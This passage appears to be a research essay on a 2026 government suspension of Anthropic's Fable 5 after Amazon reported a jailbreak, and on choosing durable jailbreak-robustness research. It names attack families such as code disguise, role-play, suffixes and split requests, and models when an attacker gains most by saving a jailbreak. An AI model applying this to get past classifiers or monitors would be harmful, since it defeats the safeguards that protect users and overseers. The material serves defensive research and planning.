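Amazon has said little publicly about its part in what followed. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon who said the company promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to them, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all leading models, including those of other developers. An Amazon spokesperson said on the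 record only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other worried companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

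Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

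Digital Today reports that the administration, rather than relying entirely on Amazon's judgement, had the National Security Agency review the findings and concluded that the evidence was sufficient. Amodei argued on the calls that the method was narrow and not a serious threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

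### Why the government acted

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company, and that Anthropic blocks access from inside China.

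Officials were also unhappy about who was getting Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, a better classifier might have removed the immediate trigger without resolving the wider dispute.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the letter before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had praised both the original safeguards and the new ones. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still leave more risk than a government will accept. Without CAISI's findings, outsiders cannot tell how it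 weighed the strength of the safeguards against the remaining risk.

Reuters also reported doubts about the legal basis for the order. Export-control experts pointed out that users access these models remotely, which the existing rules do not cover. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

### How the models came back

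On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This suggests that the government found it easier to trust a list of known users than a set of classifiers.

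The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, but that many blocked attempts should make the account easy to notice.

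Anthropic claimed that the jailbreak was minor, based on its own tests. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of an attack. Moussouris also judged the behaviour to be ordinary defensive work. She has relevant expertise and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

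It is also hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the government's decision. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic's promises to government testers during the same period may also have influenced the decision.

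### The cost of false positives

Moussouris argued during the suspension that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, because removing it would make the model worse at repairing software. The retrained classifier partly supports her argument. Anthropic says it flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, but gave no figure for the increase.

Live traffic is the best place to measure how much the classifiers disrupt harmless use, because attacks make up a tiny share of it. Suppose the classifiers interrupt 5% of sessions, the upper limit that Anthropic gave for Fable 5 at launch. If 10 of 100,000 sessions are attacks and the classifiers catch all 10, they also interrupt 4,990 harmless sessions. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests would make the same classifiers look much more precise.

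Users also send requests that testers did not think to include. A team building a cyber classifier will collect borderline questions about hacking, but may overlook how often programmers paste in broken code and ask for a fix. After a few weeks in production, the team has thousands of real examples, along with complaints from people whose work the classifier interrupted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

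Running strict safeguards before models are dangerous disrupts legitimate users much more in some domains than in others. Safeguards against chemical weapons inconvenience few people, so a developer can run them early. Cyber safeguards interrupt programmers and security teams, who get no benefit in return if the model is too weak to be dangerous. A developer might therefore start by running a new cyber classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. That would reveal the false positives, but not how users or attackers respond to being blocked.

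### Falling back to a weaker model

*Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 can be set either to refuse flagged requests or to pass them to Opus 4.8. The classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities or build cutting-edge AI.

Handing a request to a weaker model prevents only the misuse that the weaker model cannot help with. In the Amazon case, Anthropic's own tests suggest that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, the new classifier mainly changed which model found them. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the fallback is meant to withhold abilities that only Fable 5 has, and that this technique did not unlock any.

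The fallback will also need regular attention. If Anthropic replaces Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, blocked attackers get a stronger model too. If it keeps Opus 4.8 for years, legitimate users will notice a growing drop in quality when the classifiers flag their requests by mistake. Honest users also need to be told about the switch so they know why the answer got worse, but attackers can learn from the same message that their last prompt failed and try another.

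### Keeping records for 30 days

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days. It says it needs the data to study and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A bank or a law firm may not want another company to store its conversations at all.

The records are most useful after somebody reports a jailbreak. The developer can search for earlier uses, find the accounts responsible and collect variations to train on. When the government's order arrived, Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so all of its traffic should still have been within the 30-day period. A search might have helped settle whether a group linked to China had used Amazon's technique, but it would not have been easy because a request to fix code looks much the same whoever sends it.

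Keeping exchanges for thirty days is also a compromise. An attacker who spreads a project evenly over three months never has more than about a third of it on record, unless an early exchange triggers a flag and the developer keeps it longer. Longer retention would help catch such attackers but would expose more private data in a breach. A developer can estimate how much retention customers will accept only by selling a product that requires it.

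### Staff, deadlines and the off switch

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. After the suspension, it announced a team that would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It makes sense to have such a team before an emergency, since a company may face a 90-minute deadline on a Friday afternoon.

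The year of practice seems to have helped with the technical repair. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to respond to new jailbreaks by generating similar examples and training a new classifier on them. In June 2026 it trained and deployed a new classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, although the original plan concerned weapons and the new problem involved software.

Anthropic was less prepared to assess a jailbreak report jointly with a government within a few hours. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Anthropic had good technical reasons to consider the jailbreak minor, but there was no agreed severity scale, and officials would not take the company's word. Its later agreements on sharing information and testing safeguards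 address this weakness more directly than the new classifier does.

Anthropic also had no control more precise than switching the models off for everyone. A developer could prepare by verifying some customers in advance, or by building a way to disable one ability without withdrawing the whole model. Both would be useful in later emergencies, whatever caused them. However, identity checks would reduce privacy and exclude people who cannot or will not prove who they are.

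### Deciding who gets the stronger version

A developer can reduce false positives for legitimate experts by vetting them and giving them a less restricted version of the model. Vetting can establish who is asking and with what authority, which a classifier cannot do. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 for this purpose, and OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions.

Agreeing on whom to trust is difficult. Herrera and Nolan describe how Anthropic expanded access to Mythos after April 2026. It started with 12 American companies whose systems support critical infrastructure, then added some 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. It later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials about some 50 additions, including a South Korean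 telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

Each addition to the access programme probably made sense to Anthropic, because it let more organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. But each also gave access to more employees whose accounts an attacker might steal, and made the government less confident that it knew who had the model. An access programme therefore needs an agreed way to add and remove members, as well as a good initial list. A developer can reuse that process for its next model, but will have to check the members again.

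Restricting access to a model also affects defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its restrictions, and that many warned the restrictions could weaken American cyber defences. Vetting everyone who needs the model takes time, during which attackers can use other tools. Large companies will also pass vetting more easily than volunteers who maintain small but widely used software.

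### Whether attackers are waiting for better models

Developers learn about false positives almost immediately because ordinary users have no reason to hide their requests. Skilled attackers, however, may hold back their jailbreaks. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone with a strong jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model.

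The essay's model weighs two effects of waiting Δ months. The first is that the jailbreak may stop working, because the developer improves its safeguards, somebody else reports it, or it fails on a later model. If its chance of survival halves every h months, the chance that it still works is

2^(−Δ/h)

The second effect is that a more capable model is more useful to the attacker. If capability doubles every T months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, a working jailbreak will be worth

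1 + Δ/T

times its present value. An attacker who could make $100 today could make $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected value of waiting:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/T)

It pays to wait as long as the value of a working jailbreak grows faster, in percentage terms, than its chance of survival falls. The growth rate is 1/(T + Δ) per month and the rate of loss is (ln 2)/h. Setting them equal gives the best delay:

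Δ* = h/ln 2 − T, or zero if that is negative

For T, the essay uses 4.3 months. This is roughly how long it takes for the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, to double. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. The results depend heavily on how long jailbreaks last:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
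|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of one year, the attacker should wait about 13 months before using it, even though it will more likely than not have stopped working by then. If many attackers reason this way, a year with few attacks in production is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong. The most serious attacks would come later, against models that can do more damage.

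Nobody knows the half-life of private jailbreaks. The essay mentions that undisclosed software flaws survive for a long time, but this probably does not carry over to hosted models. Jailbreaks are also unlikely to stop working at a steady rate. For example, 0DIN's known jailbreaks seem to have survived the upgrade from one Opus model to the next much better than the upgrade to Fable 5. An attacker who waits for the next model risks losing more jailbreaks if the upgrade is like the one to Fable 5.

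The growth in value is just as uncertain. METR measures task length, which may not track criminal profit or military advantage. The essay acknowledges that value might level off or grow faster than the model assumes. If value doubled with every doubling of capability, anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever to use it, which no real attacker would do. Growth could also be slower than it looks, because defenders will use the same models to repair the software that attackers hope to exploit.

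The model also leaves out attackers' impatience. A criminal gang needs income, and its members may be in prison in a year. If an attacker values a payoff about 5% less for each month it is delayed, the best wait for a jailbreak with a one-year half-life drops from 13 months to 5. An intelligence agency with a steady budget has less reason to hurry, so the model probably describes state attackers better than ordinary criminals.

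Another simplification is that the attacker uses the jailbreak at a single moment. In practice, someone could start now and continue until it stopped working. Suppose the half-life is h while the jailbreak is unused and falls to u once the attacker starts using it, because each use may expose it to the developer. The best delay then becomes

(h − u)/ln 2 − T

or zero if that is negative. With h at 12 months and u at 2, the attacker should still wait about 10 months. With u at 9, there is almost no reason to wait. Good monitoring reduces u, so it limits the damage from each jailbreak but also gives skilled attackers more reason to save theirs. This is a problem for anyone who judges safeguards by the number of attacks in the logs, since better monitoring could reduce that number without making jailbreaks any harder to find.

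The essay considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though it gives no direct evidence of this. It also offers another explanation for why a developer's records may show little misuse. Many people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks may not have tried, because present models are not useful enough to them. They could start once a model can do something they want, and a developer cannot identify them from its records beforehand.

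Invited testers can fill part of this gap because they have reason to show their best attacks now. Bounties also give independent researchers a reason to report a jailbreak instead of saving it, although no bounty is likely to match what an attacker could earn from a successful attack on a bank.

A developer can also make waiting less attractive by changing its safeguards often enough that saved jailbreaks stop working. In the essay's basic model, attackers don't benefit from waiting once the half-life of saved jailbreaks is below about three months (T × ln 2). They would then do best to use their jailbreaks immediately, while the models are weaker and the developer can learn from the attempts. But the developer can measure survival only for the jailbreaks it knows about, and those attackers have saved may last much longer.

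## Choosing robustness projects for future models

When defence researchers choose between fixing something that is broken today and building something that may matter more in three years, they are betting on how long their work will stay useful, much as attackers do when they save a jailbreak for a stronger model. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Expert Survey* that uncertainty about which directions to pursue is holding back research on AI reliability and security.

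A rough calculation makes the choice easier to discuss. A project's value is its initial effect, times the chance that it still applies, times the stakes, added up over time:

V = E · ∫ P(t) · S(t) dt, from t = 0 to T months

E is the harm the work prevents each month when it is new. P(t) is the chance that the work still applies after t months, and S(t) is the stakes at that time divided by the stakes today. If the work has a half-life of h months, P(t) is 2^(−t/h). If the stakes double every year, S(t) is 2^(t/12).

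Suppose two projects have the same initial effect, but one has a half-life of 6 months and the other 36, and the stakes double every year. After two years, the stakes have quadrupled, and the perishable project has a 6% chance of still applying, compared with 63% for the durable one. Over 36 months, the perishable project is worth about 15 months of its initial effect at today's stakes, and the durable one about 78, or 5.1 times as much. If the stakes stay constant, the durable project is worth about 3 times as much.

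These inputs are invented. Nobody has measured the half-life of a research contribution, and "stakes" has no agreed unit. It is still useful to see which assumptions drive the result:

| Assumption changed | Value of durable work compared with perishable work |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 times |
| Stakes stay constant | 3.0 times |
| Stakes double every 6 months | 8.9 times |
| Durable work has a half-life of 12 months, not 36 | 2.4 times |
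| Only the first 12 months count | 1.8 times |
| The first 60 months count | 14 times |

The time horizon matters most. About half of the durable project's value comes in the third year, which is the hardest to predict. The half-life matters too, and researchers can easily overestimate it for their own work. They can use the four questions from the background section to spot a weak claim to durability, but not to estimate a half-life in months.

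A project's value is proportional to its initial effect, E, so a perishable project with five times the initial effect of the durable one is worth about as much. E also has to include the chance that the research works, so a durable method with a one-in-five chance of success is worth about as much as a patch that is certain to work.

### What the sum leaves out

A project's value also depends on whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. If a developer would have produced the same durable method six months later, only the benefit from those first six months counts, and the project's value falls from 78 to about 7. A perishable project that nobody else would have done is worth more than twice that.

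Developers already do much of this research themselves. Anthropic has a Safeguards Research Team that works on jailbreak robustness, automated red-teaming and monitoring. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building "world-class internal red-teaming" by January 2027, because it might later need to stop more sophisticated attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists this as completed on 6 October. Outside attackers can still find what a developer misses, as the AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6, but a general plan to look for more jailbreaks probably adds less than it once did.

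Access is another constraint. A university team can experiment on open-weight models, but it cannot see a hosted system's traffic, flags or account records. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* mentions an internal report, finished by April 2026, on how different data-retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic also redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. Keeping the report internal and redacting the roadmap are both reasonable, but outsiders who study data retention have to start without Anthropic's findings.

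The formula does not count the training that people get from doing research. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, argues that jailbreaks gave attackers little they could not find elsewhere, but that studying them built expertise for when models became more capable. A student whose filter is obsolete within a year may still have learned how to attack a defence properly. This training is a reason to do some research, but it favours a perishable project only if that project teaches more than a durable one would.

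### Problems that researchers cannot measure

Some projects fail without anyone being able to tell. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that another decade of work could produce little of value because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent years breaking published defences.

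Researchers studying adversarial images could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and count an attack as successful if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even with these limits, the problem remains largely unsolved. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit. Any text might elicit a harmful answer, so researchers have no fixed set of attacks against which to compare two defences.

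Strong attacks are also harder to generate automatically for language models than for image models. Programs could find worst-case images by following gradients, and defenders could use the same programs to train their models. Rando and colleagues note that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. A defender who trains on automated attacks may therefore never see the strongest ones.

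Evaluation can also become circular. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the benchmark's grader, the two tend to miss the same harmful answers. The defence can then get a nearly perfect score while letting those answers through.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

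GPT-5.6 Sol fits this distinction, since it withstood FAR.AI's collection of published techniques but not the institute's experts. The paper's title is overstated, though. The time the institute's experts needed to break biology safeguards rose from minutes to hours, which is progress against skilled attackers, if only in one domain. The point about human attackers is also out of date, because the institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking now generates universal jailbreaks automatically. Defenders may therefore regain some ability to train on strong attacks.

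Rando and colleagues recommend deciding whether a project aims to expose a real vulnerability or to understand robustness scientifically. A vulnerability can be worth demonstrating even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend small formal problems. One example would be jailbreaks that can add only a fixed-length prefix.

A formal result may describe something attackers don't do. *SmoothLLM*'s mathematical guarantee, for example, applied only to fragile suffixes. In the calculation, work on a formal problem has a small initial effect and a long half-life, and it is useful only if its lessons carry over to attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues respond that a field that can't solve the restricted problem has little hope of solving the unrestricted one.

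### What better models may fix on their own

A project is also worth less if ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem. Gleave asked whether simple jailbreaks would still work on the first dangerous models, and he saw reasons to expect either outcome. Researchers had written some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem. But more data and computing power had solved other problems after more than a decade of research had failed to.

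Scaling experiments by Gleave's team gave little reason to rely on model size alone for robustness. Gleave also pointed out that although larger models are harder to exploit, attackers gain more from exploiting them, so greater robustness may not reduce the risk.

In reply to a question from the audience, he guessed that the answer depends on the type of jailbreak. He thought gibberish suffixes should eventually stop working on a model with good internal representations and enough adversarial training. Role-play and social engineering might work better on more capable models, because those models pick up more spurious patterns from their training data. Luo and Han's later results support his prediction about suffixes, which almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4, though requests disguised as other tasks often still did. A researcher choosing between the two problems therefore has good reason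 not to work on suffixes.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, replaced such guesses with a measurement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had described robustness as a kind of progress "orthogonal to performance". Ren and colleagues tested whether this was true of common benchmarks:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability.
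2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This single number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means that more capable models always score as safer on that benchmark, and a negative correlation means that they tend to score as less safe.

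| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, reasoning questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, language questions with typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP, in which a language model writes and refines jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| GCG suffixes | −28.4% |

Improving a model's score on ANLI would mostly duplicate gains that the next model would bring anyway. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress in safety "safetywashing". They found the same split in image recognition, where accuracy on a fixed set of difficult photographs closely followed general accuracy (a correlation of 97.9%), but resistance to computed attacks did not (−41.8%).

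The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak evidence that capability did harm. With 26 models, correlations of around −30% could easily arise by chance, so the results show only that capability did not reliably help. The jailbreaks were also fixed prompts, not adapted to each model. Later studies disagree about how much capability helps against attackers who adapt, and safety training makes all their results harder to interpret.

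The same method gives some support for assuming that the stakes rise as models become more capable. Capability had a −87.5% correlation with scores on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where a higher score means the model knows less. More capable models therefore tended to know more that an attacker could use, though a multiple-choice test cannot show how fast the danger grows.

Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. They expect the list of such problems to change, since researchers can move on if developers widely adopt a technique that makes robustness improve with scale. Before applying for funding, a researcher could cheaply test a proposed robustness measure on a range of existing models to see whether scores rise with scale. A high correlation between scores and scale would be a reason to choose another project, though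 a low correlation would not show that the measure is good.

### What institutions say they want

Published research priorities are another guide, particularly to what developers would use. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* recommends building benchmarks that measure whether a jailbreak produces answers useful for real misuse, studying which attacks people would find on their own, and developing defences that respond to an attacker's earlier behaviour. Anthropic lists many of these directions because it wants progress on them but lacks the capacity to pursue them itself, which suggests that outsiders would not be duplicating its work.

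In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the AI Security Institute says its work on misuse should include realistic tests of safeguards on agents, covering what the safeguards cost and how much they inconvenience users. It also wants better ways to fix vulnerabilities quickly and to monitor for misuse after the conversation. Another project studies how people's background, training and collaboration affect their ability to jailbreak models, which would help testers judge how much effort a given number of attack hours represents. By April 2026, the institute was recruiting for a Misuse Red Team whose work includes new types of attack and advanced automated attack tools.

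The US government's AI Action Plan also called for a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by the military research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) sets out research challenges for this work, drawing on a workshop in January with eight frontier AI companies.

The private funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, starred jailbreaks as one of its favourites among the 21 topics in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), though it now warns that the page may be out of date. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it said it wanted techniques that reduce risks before they appear in real deployments.

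The 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, emphasises misalignment more, meaning models that pursue the wrong goals. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, the call's first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment, and its second concerns measurement that generalises. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to over $5 million, for projects of one to three years. A defence with a six-month half-life would probably be obsolete before a three-year project on it ended.

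These lists overlap substantially, especially on measuring real harm and looking beyond single exchanges. But the organisations talk to each other and respond to the same incidents, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A funding call is also better evidence of what an institution wants now than of what will still be useful in 2029.

### The case for perishable work

The calculation favours durable work partly because of the assumption that the stakes are lower now than they will be later. Van hamme's view that jailbreaks do little real damage is already harder to defend. Anthropic has reported an extortion operation that used its coding agent, and current models can attack a simulated company network without human help. If present models can cause serious harm, a patch that works for six months may prevent some of the harm that would occur before a durable method arrives in two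 years.

Patches also produce data. Sangfor used examples from each of its updates to train and test the next classifier. The next designer can learn which variations to expect even from a failed patch, if somebody records how attackers got past it.

Many durable methods began as attempts to fix a particular failure. For example, Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company built the exchange classifier in response to two broad categories of attack that testing had exposed. Anthropic could have only trained its old classifiers on those attacks, but the new design should also help against disguises that the testers never tried. The rule that researchers must test defences with adaptive attacks likewise came from years of broken defences that few people now use.

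The formula can include the chance that a patch leads its makers to a durable method. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and the patch itself always works, while a direct attempt at an equally durable method succeeds 30% of the time. With the figures used earlier, and ignoring any delay, the direct attempt is worth 0.3 × 78, or about 23, and the patch is worth 15 + 0.1 × 78, also about 23. The choice then depends on whether the team will follow up what it learns, and a team that only wants to raise a benchmark score probably won't.

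Perishable projects also give faster feedback. A team that deploys a filter finds out within weeks whether attackers can evade it, whereas one preparing for models three years away may work from a mistaken assumption for most of that time.

### Three sample proposals

This example compares three proposals from a university group that studies hosted models. The initial effects, half-lives and shares below are invented. Each proposal's value comes from the same 36-month calculation, with stakes that double every year. The initial effect allows for the chance that the project fails.

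| Proposal | Initial effect | Half-life | Share that nobody else would do | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for one attack family | 1.0 | 6 months | 20% | 3.0 |
| Grader validated for rare successes | 0.5 | 24 months | 60% | 19.0 |
| Method for monitoring across accounts | 0.3 | 36 months | 70% | 16.4 |

The filter would stop jailbreaks that hide a request in one style of computer code. The group can build it without special access, and it should work as soon as it is ready. But attackers can switch to another disguise, and developers can already use rapid-response methods to train such a filter from a few examples. The group could improve the proposal by studying which disguises the filter misses and why, since those findings might help defend against the next family of attacks.

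The grader would measure attack success on models that stop nearly all attacks, where most of the successes ordinary graders report are false alarms. Most of the effort would go into checking it. If a grader makes no mistakes on n harmless answers, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 harmless answers without an error, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Measuring how many harmful answers the grader misses would also require examples from well-defended models, which are rare, and the testers who have them may be unable to share them.

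Better language models will improve graders without the group's help, so a finished grader has only modest value. The procedure for validating one should last longer, because each new model may produce answers that an old grader misjudges. The group should compare the grader's judgements with people's, not with another filter's, to avoid the circularity that Rando and colleagues describe. The estimate of the grader's initial effect is especially uncertain, since a grader only helps developers choose better defences and doesn't block attacks itself. If that effect were half as large, the monitoring project would come first.

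The monitoring method would look for projects that an attacker has divided among many conversations or accounts. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* explains that it would have to pick out small groups of suspicious queries from a huge number and infer the larger task from its parts. The method doesn't depend on the wording of any jailbreak, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris's argument about repeated queries is a reason to expect it to work even when individual checks are weak. It should also transfer to new models and, with some changes, to new harms.

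The monitoring project's initial effect is low because the university group lacks access to real traffic. Made-up traffic may contain patterns that are much easier to find than those of real attackers, and the group cannot link accounts without private records such as payment details and internet addresses. A developer's staff could test the method on real traffic. If that doubled the chance of success, the project's value would rise to about 33, well above the grader's. The university group might therefore do best to propose the monitoring project only if a developer joins as a partner, and otherwise to build the grader.

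### If open-weight models catch up

The ranking assumes that the most dangerous models will remain available only through their developers' servers. Van hamme argues that attackers take the easiest route, and that an open-weight model with its refusals removed is often easier to use than a jailbroken commercial one. If open-weight models become as capable as the best hosted ones, a determined attacker whose request is blocked on a hosted service can simply download an open-weight model instead.

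Suppose that happens after a year. For simplicity, assume the filter and the monitoring method then lose all their value, while the grader keeps half because researchers can also use it to test open-weight models.

| Proposal | Value if hosted models stay ahead | Value if open-weight models catch up after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for one attack family | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Grader validated for rare successes | 19.0 | 11.6 |
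| Method for monitoring across accounts | 16.4 | 3.2 |

The monitoring project loses the most value because nearly all of it would have come in later years. That leaves it worth less than a third as much as the grader, so the partnership with a developer would no longer be enough to put it first. The grader comes out well ahead, but its task would change. Most harmful requests succeed on models without working safeguards, so judging how much the answers help an attacker matters more than accuracy on rare successes.

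The assumption that the other two lose all value is too harsh. Many people lack the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model, and some attackers would keep using hosted services, where monitoring could still catch them. The timing also matters less if open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by several months. Safeguards would then protect each new capability for a while, and a monitoring method that developers could reuse on every new model would keep much of its value.

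If open-weight models caught up with hosted models and stayed level, projects outside this list would become more attractive, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data. The institute's agenda includes this kind of work but leaves open whether workable solutions exist for open-weight models. Rando and colleagues explain that solutions may be hard to find because an attacker can change the model's weights as well as the prompt, which gives the evaluator far more possible attacks to rule out. In the calculation, such a project has a long half-life but a low chance of success, and its appeal depends on how soon the researcher expects hosted models to lose their lead.
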